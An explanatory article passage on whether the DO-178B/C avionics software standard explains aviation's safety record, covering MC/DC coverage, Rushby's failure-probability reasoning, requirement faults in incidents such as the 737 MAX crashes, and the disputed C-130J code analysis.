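*Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Whalen, Gay and colleagues, 2013) proposes a stricter version of MC/DC. To make errors visible, it requires the effect of each condition to reach a point where the test can observe it. In an experiment on seven systems, tests generated for this version generally found at least as many faults as random tests, although they still missed some.

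Developers could also apply MC/DC to the requirements. Hemmati, Arefin and Loewen (2018) propose using it on the logical constraints in a specification model, so that a tool can generate thorough tests without taking them from the code. Developers would still have to measure code coverage afterwards, because in two of the triangle programs that Chilenski examined, tests that achieved MC/DC on the requirements could fall short of it on the code.

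## Whether the standard explains aviation's safety record

When Rushby reviewed the record under DO-178B, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also made flying safer. Enhanced ground proximity warning systems, which alert pilots who are about to fly into terrain, had largely eliminated a type of accident that once caused half of all aviation deaths.

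Rushby concludes that DO-178B seems to be effective, probably because its rules reflect sound experience and companies apply them diligently. But he adds that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why", and that other features of the industry may explain part of the safety record.

He names several possible reasons for the safety record. Authorities investigate every accident and incident, and use the lessons in later rules. Passenger aircraft are much alike and change in steps 10 or 20 years apart, so one standard suits them all and committees have time to update it. Few companies develop aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers, which helps catch problems in how systems interact. In the United States, engineers who work for the manufacturers but have FAA approval do much of the oversight. They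 may know the systems better than an outside inspector would, although the arrangement looks like a conflict of interest.

If these conditions matter, safety could decline even if the standard stayed the same. Rushby was concerned that companies were outsourcing software to firms with no tradition of safety culture, and that aircraft makers were monitoring their subcontractors less closely.

### Failure rates and correctness

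Aviation authorities set a tolerable rate for each kind of failure. A catastrophic failure condition (Level A) should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures (Level B) and 10⁻⁵ for major ones (Level C).

Rushby derives the strictest figure as follows. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of these 100 conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each must have a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

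Testing can't confirm such a low failure rate, because it would take about 114,000 years. Authorities rely on DO-178B instead, but its objectives address whether the software correctly implements its requirements, and none of them measures a failure rate. Rushby calls this a conundrum. Under DO-178B, Level A has only one more objective than Level B, yet its tolerable failure rate is a hundred times lower. It is unclear why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer by any particular amount.

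His answer uses an idea from the software reliability researchers Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, who call a program "perfect" if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. A correct program may not be perfect, because it may implement a dangerous requirement. An assessor can estimate the probability that a program is perfect without having to believe that it is, and more checking should raise that probability.

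The chance of failure then has two parts:

P(failure) = P(failure if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(failure if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

A perfect program never fails, so the first product is zero. That leaves:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

If one in 100 cargo-fire programs contained a dangerous fault, and the fault made the program fail in one fire in 1,000, a randomly chosen program would have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given fire.

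Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a reactor's protection system is imperfect, and require extensive random testing to show that it rarely fails. Aviation authorities in effect assume that an imperfect program will fail, so they rely entirely on reducing the chance that a program is imperfect.

### How much credit the standard deserves

Rushby works through the formula twice for Level A software, with very different results.

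| | Favourable version | Sceptical version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per hour | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| P(failure if imperfect) | 1 | 10⁻³ |
| P(imperfect), credited to DO-178B | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ |

Rushby doubts that the absence of software-induced crashes proves that Level A software meets its target, or that DO-178B deserves all the credit. Software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several lesser incidents, and the programs involved had flown far fewer than a billion hours. The true failure rate, he says, may therefore be around 10⁻⁷ or worse. Manufacturers also test whole systems and aircraft extensively, although they claim no credit for this under DO-178B. If that testing ensures that even an imperfect program fails at a rate of only 10⁻³, DO-178B has to provide only the remaining factor of 10⁻⁴.

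Both inputs to the sceptical version are guesses. Rushby infers the failure rate from a handful of incidents, and describes the figure for testing only as plausible. The standard's share depends on both, so if testing achieves only 10⁻², that share becomes 10⁻⁵. He also admits to simplifying the mathematics, which strictly applies to failures per demand, not per hour. In slides on the same subject, he says he does not know which version is true.

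A probability of 10⁻⁴ would mean that one Level A program in 10,000 had a dangerous flaw. The true proportion may be higher. If the flawed programs behind the known incidents were Level A, the industry would need to have produced tens of thousands of Level A programs for the proportion to be that low. The calculation shows that the same good safety record is possible whether the standard contributed a lot or a little, but it can't establish how well DO-178B works.

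### Faults in the requirements

Rushby reports that essentially all known failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. His evidence is limited to published incident reports and anecdotes.

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a US National Research Council expert committee, describes a typical incident. In 2005 a fuel-management computer developed a fault on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. A backup computer was working properly, but faulty logic kept the failing one in control. One engine lost power and a second began to fluctuate before the pilot landed safely in Amsterdam. The accident with serious injuries involved an Airbus A330 off Western Australia in 2008. Its software was supposed to filter out the effect of gusts on measurements of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but it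 let false values through.

The claim that software had never caused a crash depends on whether an unsafe requirement counts as a software failure. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its wheels skidded instead of turning, so the software did not detect that the aircraft had landed and prevented the pilot from slowing it properly. The aircraft overran the runway, and people died. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) cites this as a case of software correctly implementing a requirement that was unsafe in unforeseen circumstances, and by that reasoning the software did not fail.

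The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, after Rushby's review, raise the same issue. Both involved MCAS, a flight-control function that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights false readings from that sensor caused it to push the nose down repeatedly. In their 2019 report on the first crash, Indonesia's accident investigators criticised the dependence on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported the same year that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic.

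The MCAS software did what Boeing had specified. Boeing decided to use one sensor, to let MCAS activate repeatedly and to assume that pilots would respond quickly during the aircraft's design and safety assessment, which DO-178C takes as its starting point. A supplier could have met every DO-178C objective and still delivered the same dangerous function. The 737 MAX crashes are therefore weak evidence against the standard's methods for checking code, but strong evidence that those methods alone cannot make an aircraft safe. They are also evidence against relying on experience, since few companies had more than Boeing.

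An Airbus recall in November 2025 is harder to classify. The previous month, a JetBlue A320 had pitched down without a pilot command, injuring passengers. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls, and called for changes to about 6,000 aircraft. For most, the remedy was to reinstall an earlier version of the software. Although the trigger was physical, this remedy suggests that the newer version was less well protected. In its announcement, Airbus did not say whether the requirements had omitted a protection or the code had failed to provide it.

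Rushby proposes two ways to reduce the danger from bad requirements. Engineers could extend safety analysis into the software requirements, instead of checking only that they agree with the system requirements. They could also add a simple monitor that detects violations of a safety rule during flight. If the monitor raised an alarm, other systems would ignore the faulty output. A monitor can be small enough to have a good chance of being perfect, but a false alarm could disable a function the crew needs.

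### The C-130J analysis

The most direct comparison of Level A and Level B software comes from work for the UK Ministry of Defence, in which analysts used static analysis (examining code without running it) on software for military aircraft. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) reports no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between the two levels, and surprising amounts of dead code at both.

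The rates varied much more by programming language. Software in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for formal checking, averaged 4 anomalies per thousand lines, while the worst program, written in C, had 500. Only about 1 per cent of all anomalies had safety implications.

A National Research Council committee cited an earlier paper on this work, German and Mooney's *Air Vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (2001), and described the software as already certified. Because MC/DC is the main difference between Levels A and B, the committee inferred that MC/DC, at least as this software's developers applied it, did not significantly improve the chance of finding serious defects.

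Daniels (2019) disputes the basis for that inference in the mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?*. He led one of the teams that analysed the software, which he says was for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft. He says the analysis took place in about 1996, during development, before most of the code had gone through DO-178B verification. The analysts recorded everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents.

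Daniels personally analysed the program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had used a single contractor to write the code. The engineer overseeing compliance for the FAA rejected the program, and Lockheed replaced it with another supplier's product. The certification process therefore kept the program with the highest anomaly rate in German's figures off the aircraft.

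Daniels was writing from memory more than 20 years later. His employer, Lloyd's Register, analysed only about half the software, and Daniels accepts that some of the code may have completed verification. His 2014 paper also quoted German's comparison of the levels without objection. Even so, his account is detailed and first-hand, and it persuaded at least one important reader that there was a problem. Thomas, who had co-edited the National Research Council's report, replied in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019) that if the data was as poor as Daniels said, the article "certainly misled me".

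Another reason to doubt the inference about MC/DC is that some suppliers may develop Level A and Level B software in the same way and vary only the testing, as Rushby (2007) suggests in *Just-in-Time Certification*. If so, an analysis done before testing would find similar anomalies at both levels, no matter how effective MC/DC was. The C-130J figures are still useful for comparing languages, but they provide very little evidence about whether DO-178B works.

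### How researchers could find out

A National Research Council committee accepted that avionics software had a good record, but said this was "not in itself evidence" that DO-178B's processes were necessary or cost-effective. It found no established universal link between following a process and producing dependable software, and called for much better data on failures. The committee still considered a rigorous process essential, because without one nobody could trust the developer's other evidence.

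After holding a workshop on the problem in 2014, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway argued in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and a badly designed one if nobody collects the data. They were not convinced that aviation's safety record shows the standard works. Careful developers might comply with the standard and produce safe software without the compliance being what made it safe. Accidents are also too rare to give precise failure rates, and assessors may apply the same rules differently.

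Researchers would first have to agree on what it means for a standard to work. Graydon and Holloway discuss several possibilities. A standard might limit uncertainty about whether software is safe, prevent particular mistakes, or keep incompetent developers out of the industry. It might also work by giving certifiers the power to refuse a bad product, as happened with the C-130J program, even if many of the standard's detailed requirements had little value.

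Each way of gathering evidence has drawbacks. Historical records cover real projects, but companies are reluctant to release them and don't all count defects the same way. Surveys collect opinions, which may be wrong. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of one technique, but professional engineers rarely have time to take part, and results from a small exercise may not apply to a flight-control system. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could anonymise company data, and that employers could let engineers volunteer for experiments.

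Daniels proposed a more modest experiment in his 2014 paper. One team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D. Another would verify it to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A, recording the defects found and the effort spent at each stage. This would provide the figures on cost and fault detection by level that the industry lacks. But it would not test how well DO-178B prevents mistakes during development, and results from one program and two teams might not be representative.

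Holloway approached the question from the text of the standard. The committee that wrote DO-178C presumably had reasons to believe that the standard's objectives make software acceptable, but the document does not set them out as a complete argument. In the NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon reconstructed this argument as an assurance case. They worked up from Level D to Level A, showing which evidence supports each conclusion and what the argument assumes.

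The argument's main assumption is that the system requirements are sound, and the incidents show that this is its weak point. Holloway and Graydon also had difficulty identifying the reasoning that connects particular evidence to particular conclusions. Writing the argument down helps critics find gaps and helps developers judge whether a new technique can replace an old one. But showing that the techniques work as well as the argument assumes still requires data from real projects or experiments.

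### The case for the standard

Defenders can make a strong case without claiming that DO-178B explains all of aviation's safety record. In 2014 Daniels counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service and no loss of a passenger aircraft attributed to software failure. The claim about losses has needed careful wording since the 737 MAX crashes. His narrower point is that very few incidents have come from software that failed to meet its requirements. DO-178B is meant to prevent such failures, so it appears to achieve its aim.

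The pattern of faults also seems to support the standard, rather than outside factors, as the explanation for aviation's safety record. Caution and experience should prevent bad requirements as well as bad code, yet the known failures cluster in the requirements, where DO-178B does least. This argument is weaker if the same pattern appears outside aviation, and it may. The National Research Council cites a study of fatal computer-related accidents, not confined to aircraft, that attributed only 3 per cent of the failures caused by developers' mistakes to coding errors. Requirements may be harder to get right than code in every industry.

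The standard may also have helped create the safety culture. The committee thought that demanding rules could raise professional standards, drive out less skilled engineers and make people more willing to do laborious work. An engineer at a large American computer company told the committee that being forced to spend money on safety had made managers more open to good practice in general. If the same happens in avionics, crediting culture instead of DO-178B would understate the standard's effect.

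Daniels mainly warns that as long as nobody knows why DO-178B works, a company or regulator that cuts costs by dropping an apparently useless objective might remove something that prevents accidents. This is a good reason to test an objective before dropping it. But the argument applies equally to useless and vital objectives, so it is least persuasive for the most expensive objectives, where better evidence would be worth the most.
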